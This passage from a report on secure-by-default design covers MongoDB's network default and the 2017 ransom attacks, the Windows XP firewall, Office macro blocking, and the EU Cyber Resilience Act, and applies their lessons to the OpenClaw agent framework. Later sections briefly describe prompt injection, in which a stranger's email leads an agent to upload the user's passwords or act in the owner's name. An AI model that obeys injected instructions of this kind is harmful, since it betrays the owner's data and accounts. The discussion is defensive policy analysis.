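In February 2012 Roman Shtylman filed a bug report titled *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*. He argued that the default should be "to lockdown as much as possible". The fix came a little over two years later, in version 2.6, but according to MongoDB's release notes, only the official RPM and DEB packages for Linux then listened on loopback by default. All other downloads followed in version 3.6, which NetSec.News reported was due in December 2017.

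John Matherly, who created the search engine Shodan, tested past versions of MongoDB for Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* and found that 2.4.14, a maintenance release from April 2015, still listened on every interface by default. People who stayed on the 2.4 series for stability therefore still got the unsafe default about a year after 2.6 changed it.

The protection in 2.6 was also easy to lose, because it was one line in a configuration file. Without that line, the program still listened on every network interface. A later correction by MongoDB shows that a comment in the file told users to disable the line if they wanted outside connections. An owner who replaced the file with one from a tutorial could remove the protection without knowing it existed. Version 3.6 moved the default into the program, so MongoDB now listens only on loopback if the line is missing.

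MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* describes two other additions in 3.6. If the owner hasn't chosen an address, the server warns that it is not accepting outside connections and prints instructions for changing this. A new switch, `--bind_ip_all`, makes the server listen on every network interface. The release notes advise owners to consider turning on authentication before they open the server, but 3.6 does not require it.

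### Warnings before the attacks

In February 2015 three students in Saarbrücken, Jens Heyens, Kai Greshake and Eric Petryka, reported that about 40,000 MongoDB databases were open to the internet. Saarland University said the databases exposed several million pieces of customer data, including names, addresses and emails. It also said its security centre had contacted the vendor and data protection authorities. The students warned, as quoted in SecurityWeek, that a less experienced administrator who followed MongoDB's guidelines could easily overlook the security settings.

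A port scan for MongoDB databases returned 39,890 results. Softpedia's *About 40,000 MongoDB Databases Found Open Online* adds that some owners blocked such scans, which would make the count too low. It also reports that some results were honeypots, which are decoys that researchers leave open to study attackers.

Other counts the same year were similar. In July, Matherly found nearly 30,000 instances with no access control, holding 595 terabytes of data. SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015) reported in August that the Swiss security company BinaryEdge had found more than 39,000. By December, Matherly's count had risen to 35,000, according to Loeb (2015), although new installations from the official packages were supposed to listen only on loopback by then.

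After one exposure, MongoDB's vice president of strategy, Kelly Stirman, said there was "no security issue with MongoDB" and that the risk came from how a user might configure it. Avery (2016) agreed, calling such cases operator error in *MongoDB, security, and how not to get stung*.

### The ransom wave of January 2017

Attackers began deleting open databases and leaving ransom notes around New Year's Day 2017. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) reports that the number of hijacked installations rose from 200 to 2,000 by 3 January, 10,500 by 6 January and 27,000 by 9 January.

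Two volunteers did most of the counting. Victor Gevers of the Dutch GDI Foundation, who had discovered the attacks, tracked victims in a public spreadsheet with help from Niall Merrigan, a developer in Norway. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported on 10 January that Merrigan's count had reached at least 29,000, while the security company Flashpoint had separately confirmed at least 20,000 deletions. *Need help because your MongoDB installation was hit by ransomware* (2017) reported that the total passed 32,000 two days later. At the end of the month, Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) described a scan that found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them held to ransom. This independent method gave about 28,000 ransomed servers, close to the volunteers' total.

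The attack took little skill: according to Merrigan, the attackers used Shodan to find an open server, connected without a password, listed its databases and deleted them, sometimes without copying anything first. The first attacker asked for 0.2 bitcoin, about $220 according to Sophos' *Thousands of MongoDB databases compromised and held to ransom* (2017). Others copied the method and replaced each other's ransom notes, so victims could not tell who had their data, if anyone did, and very few of those who paid got it back.

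ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* reports that Andreas Nilsson, MongoDB's director of product security, replied that the attacks were "preventable with the extensive security protections built into MongoDB" and that the documentation explained how to use them. Both statements were true, but users had to turn on password protection themselves, and those who hadn't read the documentation were the most likely to leave it off. Nilsson also knew the history of the network default, since MongoDB's tracker lists him as the person assigned to Shtylman's report.

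By May 2017 the developers had built the change for version 3.6. They said they made it to let people use small and test installations locally without exposing them to the internet, and they did not mention the attacks. Still, this fix came about four months after the attacks, while the first had come more than two years after a bug report. That fits Anderson's view that makers improve security once neglecting it starts to hurt them.

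A second wave of attacks began in September, when the new default was not yet in a production release. Paganini (2017), in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*, reports that one group hit 22,000 databases in a week, whereas the first wave had taken nearly a month to reach 45,000. By then the volunteers' spreadsheet listed almost 76,000, but attackers had hit some databases repeatedly, so the number of separate victims may have been lower.

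### Why exposure outlasted the new default

Some MongoDB databases were still exposed eight years after version 3.6. In *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, Morag (2026) used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, 3,100 of which were open to anyone. Attackers had already wiped 1,416 of those 3,100 and left a ransom note.

| Date | Source | Databases counted as open |
|---|---|---|
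| February 2015 | Saarland University | 39,890 |
| July 2015 | Shodan | nearly 30,000 |
| August 2015 | SiliconANGLE, on BinaryEdge | over 39,000 |
| December 2015 | Loeb, on Shodan | 35,000 |
| January 2017 | KrebsOnSecurity, on Shodan | over 52,000 |
| January 2026 | Morag, on Shodan | 3,100 |

Shodan's count of open servers fell by about 90 percent between July 2015 and January 2026. The safer default probably helped, and so did the attacks, which gave owners a strong reason to close their servers. Many old machines must also have been switched off. The counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

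In the early years, the main problem was old versions still in use. In July 2015, over a year after version 2.6, 40 percent of the open instances Matherly found ran version 1.8.1, which was already very old. Most were in the cloud. Matherly guessed that hosting companies seldom updated their ready-made server images. If so, a customer installing MongoDB for the first time could still get an old version with the old default. Gevers and Merrigan said the ransom attackers were also hitting old instances on cloud hosts, mostly Amazon's. Rapid7 found that most of the affected hosting companies did not offer base images with secure defaults for these databases.

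Copied settings can recreate the problem on new software. Morag searched Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, for a command that starts MongoDB listening on every network interface, and found it in 763 images. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. These images expose a database only if the owner also connects the container's port to the host machine, which people commonly do so that their other programs can reach the database.

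The news reader NewsBlur lost its database this way in June 2021. Its operator had set no database password and relied on a firewall that admitted only his own servers. When he moved MongoDB into a Docker container, Docker added its own rule to the system's network filter, which opened the database port to the internet while the firewall still showed as active. According to NewsBlur's *Story of a hacking* (2021), the new server went live at 6:10 p.m., and at 9:35 p.m. an automated program connected and began deleting databases within seconds.

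The attacker claimed in the ransom note to have a backup, but the server's traffic records showed that no data had left. NewsBlur recovered within hours because its operator had kept the old server. He then planned to add passwords and a private network, and to stop most database accounts from deleting whole databases.

### A comparison by software version

The best evidence on what a changed default achieves comes from other programs. For *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (2022), Karl, Musch and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 internet in June 2021 for 18 applications that let whoever controls them run code, such as tools for managing groups of servers. They found 4,221 copies that anyone could take over without logging in. They also tried to identify each copy's version, and so the default it had shipped with.

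| Application | Default | Copies found | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Closed | 706,235 | 0.1% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Password since December 2016 | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Zeppelin | Open | 1,033 | 7.9% |
| Nomad | Open | 1,231 | 59.2% |
| Hadoop | Open | 923 | 60.2% |
| Docker's control interface | Open | 893 | 73.6% |

Programs with open defaults usually did much worse, though the gap was small for Zeppelin. The programs also have different users, so the default may not explain the whole difference.

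Comparing versions of the same program avoids part of this problem. Jupyter Notebook, which lets people write and run code in a browser, began generating a random password in version 4.3. In 2021, most open copies of Jupyter were old versions. Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, never changed its default, and its open copies were spread fairly evenly across old and new releases. This suggests that Jupyter's change prevented many new exposures.

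But most of the open notebooks ran releases from shortly after the change, which ask for a password unless someone removes it. Karl and colleagues found many complaints from users who could no longer open a notebook they had used for years. In the accepted answer on the programming site Stack Overflow, which has over 80,000 views, a user warned that removing the password was very unsafe and then explained how to do it. People used to the open default had a reason to restore it that new users didn't have.

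The researchers checked the 4,221 open copies every three hours for four weeks. At the end, more than half were still open, 43.2 percent had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 3.2 percent were online but secured. Owners updated just 2.4 percent of the copies in that time, so even a perfect new default would have reached few of them.

### Redis and Elasticsearch

Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, had a similar problem. BinaryEdge's 2015 scan found 35,330 Redis instances without authentication. BinaryEdge told The Register (2015) that organisations had exposed Redis directly to the internet even though its developers had clearly said not to.

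In 2016 Redis added protected mode. If the owner has set neither a password nor a network address, the server responds normally only to programs on the same machine and sends everyone else an error message that explains the options. Protected mode links these two settings, which MongoDB treats separately, but an owner can turn it off.

Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data, has had stronger security defaults than MongoDB since version 8.0 in 2022. It creates a password and turns on encryption when it first starts. The password still protects the data if the owner later opens the server to the network, whereas opening a MongoDB server removes the only protection its defaults provide.

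There are no good measurements of either change. *NoSQL security* (2022) still found Redis servers that exposed sensitive data, but did not compare versions from before and after protected mode. Security Affairs' *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* covers 65,907 exposed systems between May 2021 and May 2026, of which 46.3 percent carried a ransom or wipe note. That period includes the release of Elasticsearch 8.0, but the percentage combines several products and all their versions.

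### What an open agent adds

The database cases support setting safe defaults before self-hosted software spreads, and building them into the program instead of a configuration file. They also support having two barriers, because people who run servers often have a good reason to open the network address. OpenClaw does better than MongoDB on this point because its gateway now requires a token or password.

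An intruder can do more damage with an agent than with a database. Someone who gets into a database can copy, change or delete its contents, which may include passwords for other systems. With control of an agent, they can also run commands, read new email and send messages in the owner's name, without needing passwords for those services because the agent is already logged in.

Karl and colleagues' test servers are a closer parallel, because the applications on them could run commands. The researchers recorded 2,195 attacks over four weeks, and in the sample they examined, most intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The servers held no mailboxes or company accounts, so attackers had little to take besides computing power.

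Recovering from a hijacked agent is also harder. NewsBlur could restore its data from a copy, but a backup can't recall an email or make a stolen document private again. The agent's owner has to revoke its access to every connected service and check what it did in each one. An intruder who wants to keep reading her mail has no reason to leave a ransom note, so she may also find out late.

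## Microsoft's late changes to the Windows firewall and Office macros

MongoDB's safer default did not reach servers that nobody updated. Microsoft had far more copies of its software to fix, but it could send new settings to many of them through its own updates. It used updates to turn on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, and in 2022 it began using them to block macros (small programs stored inside documents) by default in Office files from the internet. Both protections already existed as opt-in controls, and attackers had spent years exploiting computers that didn't use them.

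### A firewall that users had to find

Windows XP went on sale in October 2001 with a built-in firewall that was off by default. To turn it on, users had to run a wizard or find the setting among their network connections. According to *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to a later update (Andersen and Abella, 2004), many people found this too difficult, which left many computers without firewall protection.

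Less than three months after the launch, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent all staff a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. He wrote that Microsoft had won customers by adding features and making its platform easy to extend, but that staff should now choose security fixes over new features when they had to pick one. He also wrote that products should emphasise security "right out of the box". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the memo with a sceptical introduction. Gates had praised a change to the email program Outlook as a good example, but The Register replied that it had taken years of public humiliation to get it.

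The memo fits Anderson and Moore's prediction that a platform's owner adds security after capturing the market. But Microsoft left XP's firewall off by default for another two and a half years.

### How Blaster spread

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the Windows service that handles remote procedure calls, which let a program on one computer use a program on another. The Blaster worm appeared 26 days later. An infected computer tried to connect to one network address after another on port 135, where the service listened. If a machine accepted the connection and lacked the patch, a malformed request made it run the attacker's code and download a copy of the worm, which then began searching for more machines from there.

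Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003) reported on the day the Blaster worm appeared that it needed no action from the user, such as opening an email or visiting a website. In the first few hours, the number of infected computers doubled about every nine minutes. Few people can install a patch that fast, so protection had to be in place before the worm arrived.

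XP's firewall could have provided that protection. Riley explains in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* that the firewall allows all outgoing traffic and normally blocks incoming traffic that doesn't answer an earlier request. When a user opens a web page, her computer requests it, so the firewall lets the reply in. Blaster's connection to port 135 doesn't answer a request, so the firewall drops it and the vulnerable service never receives the malformed message.

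A firewall that is on by default works even if nobody has heard of the worm. Andersen and Abella write that one would have greatly reduced Blaster's impact whether or not people had installed the patch. It doesn't stop an infected attachment, however, because the user's own email program starts the download.

The firewall also doesn't stop an infected computer from sending traffic out. Microsoft had tested outbound blocking, but according to Riley, the many dialog boxes confused most users. The company gave up some protection to avoid the kind of constant questions that later got users of coding agents into the habit of clicking "approve".

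### Service Pack 2

Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP, in August 2004. It turned the firewall on for every network connection, on upgraded computers as well as new ones. It also closed a gap of at least a few seconds at startup, when the network was running but the older firewall had not yet loaded its rules.

Some programs, such as those for sharing files directly between users, have to accept connections from outside. The new firewall kept a list of exceptions for them. The first time an unlisted program tried to listen for connections, a prompt let an administrator unblock it, keep it blocked or decide later. Windows saved a decision to block or unblock, so the prompt did not reappear for that program. A user without administrator rights could only see a notice that the program was blocked.

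The change still broke many of the tools that support staff used to manage office computers remotely, because the firewall blocked port 445, which those tools needed. Andersen and Abella give a one-line command to reopen the port and warn that an open port can be a weakness.

By July 2005, Microsoft had distributed more than 218 million copies of the service pack, equal to about 59 percent of the 371 million XP installations estimated by the research company IDC (Bekker, 2005, *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent*). The share of computers running it could have been higher or lower, since a single copy could be installed across a whole office or never used.

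### Infections before and after the update

Microsoft (2005) reported that users of Windows XP Service Pack 2 were 13 to 15 times less likely than users of earlier XP versions to be infected by "some of the most prevalent" malicious software. The figure comes from the company's internal analysis, which it presented at a conference where it urged business partners to adopt its newest products. Because the claim covers only some of the most prevalent malware, Microsoft could have chosen the examples that showed the largest reductions.

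The figures for Blaster alone show the same pattern. In late 2005 Microsoft's free removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of the worm a day. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that 79 percent of the removals were from the original XP and 21 percent from Service Pack 1. Almost none were from Service Pack 2, although it was probably installed on a large share of XP computers by then.

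These numbers show that the update as a whole worked, but not how much the firewall contributed. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) notes that the update also included earlier security fixes. Its users therefore had the Blaster patch even if they hadn't installed it before. Another change made the component that Blaster attacked refuse anonymous calls from other computers by default. Either the patch or this change would probably have stopped the worm with the firewall off.

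The users differed too. Jason Garms, who worked on Microsoft's anti-malware tools, told Naraine that the vast majority of people with Service Pack 2 had turned on automatic updates, so they would have had fewer infections than other people even without a firewall. A fair test would compare computers with the same patches but different firewall settings, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published one. Garms credited the firewall specifically, saying that the company "saw an immediate benefit" against malware that attacks through the network. Given how Blaster spread, the firewall very likely did reduce infections, but it is unknown by how much.

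Garms also attributed Blaster's long survival to people reinstalling Windows from their original discs, which restored both the unpatched service and the old firewall setting. Many of the daily removals were reinfections that happened this way. Old cloud images similarly kept producing open MongoDB servers.

Network worms did not disappear, either. *MS08-067*, by Mador, Childs and Misner, compares Blaster with later outbreaks, including Conficker in 2008, which used a newly found flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The firewall blocked connections to that service by default, but offices that shared files or printers had often made an exception for computers on the local network, so one infected laptop could reach the others.

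Other malware spread by routes the firewall had never covered. Microsoft reported that worms spread through email, file-sharing networks and instant messages accounted for 35 percent of the computers the removal tool cleaned in 2006.

### Macro warnings

Office macros can save a lot of work, for example by turning a page of sales figures into a monthly report. But a macro can also download and run another program, so opening a document from a stranger can be as dangerous as running software from one.

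Criminals and pranksters were already abusing Office macros in the 1990s. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) recounts that the macro virus Concept appeared in 1995 and reportedly caused half of all virus infections by late 1997. In 1999, the Melissa worm emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's contact list.

The earliest affected versions of Word gave no warning. Microsoft offered a separate scanner for them that looked only for the Concept virus, according to *WD*, an archived Microsoft support note. Word 97 asked users whether to enable the macros in a document. By default, Word 2000 and Word 2002 disabled macros unless they had a digital signature from a trusted source, according to a 2001 Microsoft security bulletin.

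Microsoft later returned to letting the user decide whether to run macros. Office disabled them at first but showed a bar with a button to enable them. Microsoft already knew this approach was weak. Its *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* explains that users had usually treated risky and safe files alike, accepting the risk and enabling the macros. One design principle for the new version was to avoid asking questions that users might not be able to answer, but the button still left them with such a question.

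In 2010 Microsoft added Protected View, which opens a downloaded document in a read-only sandbox until the user leaves it. To get users to leave, attackers put a picture at the top of the document, often made to look like an official notice, explaining that the user had to click the buttons to see the contents. Check Point Research writes that tens of thousands of users fell for this. A user who believes the document is an invoice or a court summons sees the warning as one more obstacle to reading it.

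### The option for administrators

In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting to block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet, as described in *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*. With the setting on, an employee who followed an attacker's instructions and left Protected View would find no button for enabling the macro. Microsoft reported at the time that 98 percent of the threats aimed at Office in its business email data used macros. That is a share of detections, many of which would not have led to an infection.

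The setting that blocks Office macros from the internet was off by default until 2022, as Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* points out. Microsoft recommended it for years, and many companies used it, but an opt-in control for administrators can't help people who don't have an administrator. Check Point Research gives the example of a 17-year-old with a free antivirus program and no security department, and argues that only Microsoft could have protected her.

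### How the 2022 block works

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that five Office programs on Windows would block internet macros by default. The block relies on the "Mark of the Web", a label that Windows attaches to a file when it arrives from the internet, for example as a download or an email attachment. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out the checks that Office makes when someone opens a marked file with macros:

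1. If the file is in a folder the user or administrator has designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If the macros carry a signature from a publisher that the computer trusts, they run.
3. If the administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled macros in this file before the change, they still run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

Before the change, the last step led to a bar with a button that let the user run the macro. Now the bar has only a "Learn More" button, which opens a page about the risk. To run the macro anyway, the user must save the file, open its properties in Windows and tick a box marked "Unblock".

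A determined user can therefore still run a malicious macro, and an attacker can still send instructions for doing so. But one careless click no longer runs the attacker's program, as it did when Office only showed a warning. The click now opens an explanation, and the user has to leave the document and complete several unfamiliar steps before anything runs. People who really need the macro will usually manage this, while someone who only wants to see an invoice is more likely to give up or ask for help.

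### Two weeks of reversal

The block reached people testing early versions of Office on 12 April 2022 and then began to reach more users. On 30 June the owner of a software business wrote on Microsoft's forum that they were "hugely concerned" about the effect on clients (akountourides, 2022, *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*). Another customer, whose company made Excel reports, complained on Microsoft's announcement page that clients were contacting them about the block every day.

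On 6 July a user asked on the same page whether Microsoft had removed the block. An employee confirmed that it had and apologised that the rollback had started before the company announced it, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022). Microsoft notified administrators the next day and cited customer feedback as the reason, according to Constantinescu's *Microsoft Withdraws Decision to Restrict Office Macros by Default* (2022). The rollback dismayed security specialists. The researcher Shane Huntley called it a "sad decision" and thought the block would do far more good than all the blog posts about threats, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns* (2022).

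Microsoft had promised that the rollback was temporary, and on 20 July it announced that the block was returning, according to Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* (2022). The only changes it described were to its instructions, which now covered cases such as files on a company's shared drive. The block reached companies on the slowest update schedule in January 2023 and has never applied to Office on a Mac.

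### Fewer macros, more disk images and shortcuts

Proofpoint, a security company that filters email for businesses, measured how attackers responded. Its staff examine malicious emails and group them into campaigns. The company's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) compares October 2021 with June 2022.

| Type of attachment | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | down about 66% |
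| ISO files (disk images) | up over 150% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | up nearly 175% |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | up 1,675% |

A container file, such as an ISO or RAR, holds other files. When someone downloaded one, Windows marked the container but not the spreadsheet inside it. Office then treated the spreadsheet as a local file and offered the old button. Attackers could also leave out macros and put a program, or a shortcut that launched one, in the container.

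Proofpoint attributes the shift to Microsoft's announcements and calls it one of the largest changes in email attacks in recent history. But for most of the nine months, ordinary users could still enable a macro with one click, so the block can't have caused most of the fall. Some attackers probably moved early because they knew it was coming. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of Excel macro, and the 66 percent figure includes those macros. A single busy group can also change the totals. Use of the older macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was sending more email, and dropped again when that group changed its methods.

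### Whether total harm fell

The percentages alone don't show whether attacks fell overall, because each has a different starting point. Computer Weekly reports some of the underlying counts, including that Proofpoint saw just under 70 campaigns using the main type of Office macro in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, a drop of about 49.

A 175 percent rise in campaigns with container files and shortcuts would cancel out a drop of 49 if there were 28 such campaigns in October 2021. The total number of campaigns went up if there were more than 28 that month, and down if there were fewer. This calculation is rough, since one campaign can use several types of file, but it shows that we can infer little about the total from a 66 percent fall.

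The number of campaigns is a poor measure of harm because a campaign may send anywhere from a few hundred emails to millions, and Proofpoint's figures don't include how many recipients were infected. The comparison of XP versions used counts of infected computers, but there is no similar comparison for macros.

Check Point Research argued in February 2022 that the block would help even if attackers found ways around it, because those ways cost money. It described a Nigerian spammer who resented every expense and might give up if he had to pay another $300 a year for a tool to get past the block. This is plausible for the least skilled criminals, but the better organised ones kept going. Proofpoint later found that they had replaced their predictable methods with a series of rapidly changing ones, which takes effort but also makes their emails harder for defenders to recognise.

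The block very likely protected many people from macro attacks. The evidence doesn't show that fewer people were infected overall, and the growth in other attachments suggests that any net reduction was well below 66 percent.

### Why macros took so much longer

Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default about three years after it released XP. It began blocking macros in Office files from the internet by default 27 years after the Concept macro virus appeared, and six years after it gave administrators the option to block them.

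Compatibility explains much of the difference. Most home computers have no reason to accept connections from strangers, so most people lost nothing when the firewall blocked them. But a macro in an emailed spreadsheet may be malware or may be how a company sends its clients their monthly accounts. Office can't reliably distinguish the two, so any block strict enough to stop the malware also interrupts legitimate work.

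Microsoft also hears at once about the problems a safe default causes but seldom about the infections it prevents, which worsens the incentive problem that Anderson described. Customers whose spreadsheets stop working know the cause and complain the same day, while those who avoid an infection never find out. Blaster helped overcome this problem for the firewall because it harmed a great many customers in the same week, whereas macro attacks harmed them one at a time.

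Users of agent frameworks are coming to depend on the current defaults in the same way. An OpenClaw user may have spent months automating her work with commands that run directly on her computer. If an update moved those commands into a sandbox, some would fail, and she might turn the sandbox off permanently. The maintainers could have avoided this by turning it on before she built anything, and the change would break more tasks the longer they wait.

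Microsoft's experience suggests some ways to make a late change easier on users. It blocked only macros from the internet and left a company's own files alone. It gave customers several ways to approve the macros they needed, and organisations that had already turned on the 2016 setting were unaffected when blocking became the default. It also let macros keep running in files where users had already enabled them, which spared users some trouble but did nothing to protect them from any malicious files among these.

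The most useful of these measures, separating material by its source, is the hardest to copy. Office can check a file's label before running anything in it. OpenClaw labels outside content too, but a command the model proposes carries no label showing whether it came from the owner's request or a stranger's email. Spreadsheets taken out of disk images lost their labels in much the same way. A framework can get around this by restricting the whole task once the agent has read outside content, for example by requiring approval for any further shell commands. That would prevent the attacker's email from causing the agent to upload the user's passwords unnoticed, but it would also interrupt much of the ordinary work people let an agent read their email for.

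## Laws that require safe defaults

Microsoft decided for itself when to turn on the Windows firewall and when to block macros. A law can set the date for all sellers, so that no seller loses its lead by adding security before its competitors do. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest law of this kind. It regulates whoever supplies the software, while China's notices restricted who could install OpenClaw.

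### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, if it can connect to a device or network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

An annex to the Act lists the technical requirements. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the most relevant one, which is that products must come with "a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state, and manufacturers may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. The update rule addresses the problem that kept old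 MongoDB servers exposed, but only for products sold under the Act.

Tailor-made products are an exception, because the manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that such a contract can change only two of the essential requirements. A developer who builds a custom agent for a bank could therefore agree to leave its sandbox off. A company selling the same agent to everyone presumably could not qualify for the exception by adding a clause to its standard contract.

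After the sale, manufacturers must also test the product regularly, fix flaws and give people a way to report them. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), this support must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A manufacturer that builds on open-source components must also check those components and report any flaws to their maintainers.

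### Dates and penalties

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. These duties also cover products already on the market.

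Most other duties, including the one on default settings, start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act is not binding and changed no duty or date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

A company that breaks the technical requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2.5 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €600 million. Authorities can also order a product off the market. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

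A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault, and a lack of security updates can count as a defect. In Anderson's terms, this raises the share of the harm that manufacturers bear.

### Who would have to comply

Suppose the user with the plumber's invoice can get the same agent from a volunteer, a foundation or a company.

The volunteer publishes the code for free and controls its releases, as Steinberger did in January 2026. According to Orrick, an individual who does this is outside the Act. The volunteer would become a manufacturer by charging for the software, using it to make money from another service, or requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. The effect of donations is less clear. The Act's introduction lists donations that exceed costs as a possible sign of commercial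 activity, but under the July guidance, even these donations are acceptable unless they are in effect a price for access.

The OpenClaw Foundation would probably be an "open-source software steward", the Act's term for an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The foundation employs people who make the releases, and companies such as Nvidia contribute engineers' time and build their own products on OpenClaw. No authority appears to have ruled on the foundation's status, and that status could change if it started selling the software.

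From December 2027, stewards must have a policy for secure development and vulnerability handling, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to the European Commission. They cannot be fined. They also do not have to ship safe defaults, so steward status would not require the foundation to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox.

A company that sells an agent for customers to install is a manufacturer. If it sells only a hosted version, its status depends on how customers access the agent. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission does not count a web application as a product if people use it only through a browser. But if the company also supplies its own phone app, the app is a product. The hosted agent also falls under the Act if the company is responsible for the agent's development and the app needs the agent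 to work.

| Supplier | Likely status | Must ship safe defaults | Can be fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, free code | Outside the Act | No | No |
| Foundation, free code | Steward | No | No |
| Company, paid software to install | Manufacturer | Yes | Yes |
| Company, hosted agent in a browser only | Outside the Act | No | Not under this Act |
| Company, hosted agent with its own app | Manufacturer | Yes, probably including the hosted part | Yes |

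The exemption for free software matters more here than the one for browser-only services, because it would have covered OpenClaw during the weeks when it spread fastest and its security was weakest. The host of a browser-only service can change everyone's settings at once, as Zoom did, and a different EU directive sets security duties for larger cloud providers.

The July guidance treats a company that sells one edition of a program and gives another away as the manufacturer of the first and the steward of the second. Fermigier points out that the legal basis for this is uncertain. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to bar a manufacturer from being the steward of any product, while the French text seems to bar it only from being the steward of the same product. Both versions have equal legal force, and the Commission can revise its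 guidance.

The Act probably would not cover ClawHub either, because hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. The Act defines software as computer code, and most skills contain only written instructions, so they may not even count as software.

### What "secure by default" could mean for an agent

Under the Act, manufacturers must assess the risks of their product's intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, then choose protections that suit those risks. The Act does not list the settings an agent must have.

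According to Orrick, manufacturers cannot decide what is acceptable under the guidance based on their own tolerance for risk or on cost, and they may have to change what a product does if the available protections are not enough. On that reading, a company selling a packaged version of OpenClaw with the sandbox off would struggle to justify giving the agent both unread email and an unrestricted shell by default. The company might use the maintainers' defence that the agent serves one trusted operator who wants it to run commands, but it is easy to foresee that the agent will also read email from strangers.

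The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply to agents. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. Prompt injection arguably meets this definition, even though OpenClaw's maintainers close reports that show only prompt injection. A strict authority could conclude that the ban covers every agent that reads outside content. Authorities are more likely to accept agents that limit the damage with a sandbox or restricted permissions, because the Act requires security appropriate to the risk. Nobody has tested this interpretation yet.

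Industry standards could eventually settle some of these questions. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. By mid-September 2026 the EU had not recognised any standard for this purpose, according to Fermigier.

The Act should not discourage manufacturers from tightening settings later. A substantial change to a product can require a new assessment, but a security update that only lowers risk normally does not. A company could therefore turn on a sandbox in an update without a new assessment, unless the update also changed the product's purpose or created new risks.

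### Laws against default passwords

Britain and California have narrower laws that deal mainly with passwords on physical devices. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords, which most owners had never changed.

California's law, which took effect in January 2020, requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this standard if it has a password unique to it, or if it makes the user set up a new login before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

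The UK's rules, in force since 29 April 2024, ban universal default passwords on consumer devices. Each device must have a unique password or let the user choose one. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, although they can choose how long that is. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

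An inspector can check a password rule in minutes, while "secure by default" is harder to check. But a narrow rule misses problems its drafters did not foresee. Early versions of MongoDB had no password at all, so a ban on shared passwords, read literally, would not have applied to them even if it had covered software. Neither law does much to secure agents, because the UK exempts most laptops and desktop computers, and California does not make device makers responsible for outside software that owners add.

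There is little good evidence of what either law achieved. The best test would compare devices made before and after each law, much as Karl and colleagues compared versions of Jupyter Notebook, but no such comparison seems to exist. The two laws' effects would also be hard to separate, because a manufacturer that changed its factory passwords for California would probably sell the same device in Britain. Neither law changes the passwords on devices that were already installed, such as a camera from 2015.

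### Voluntary advice on agents

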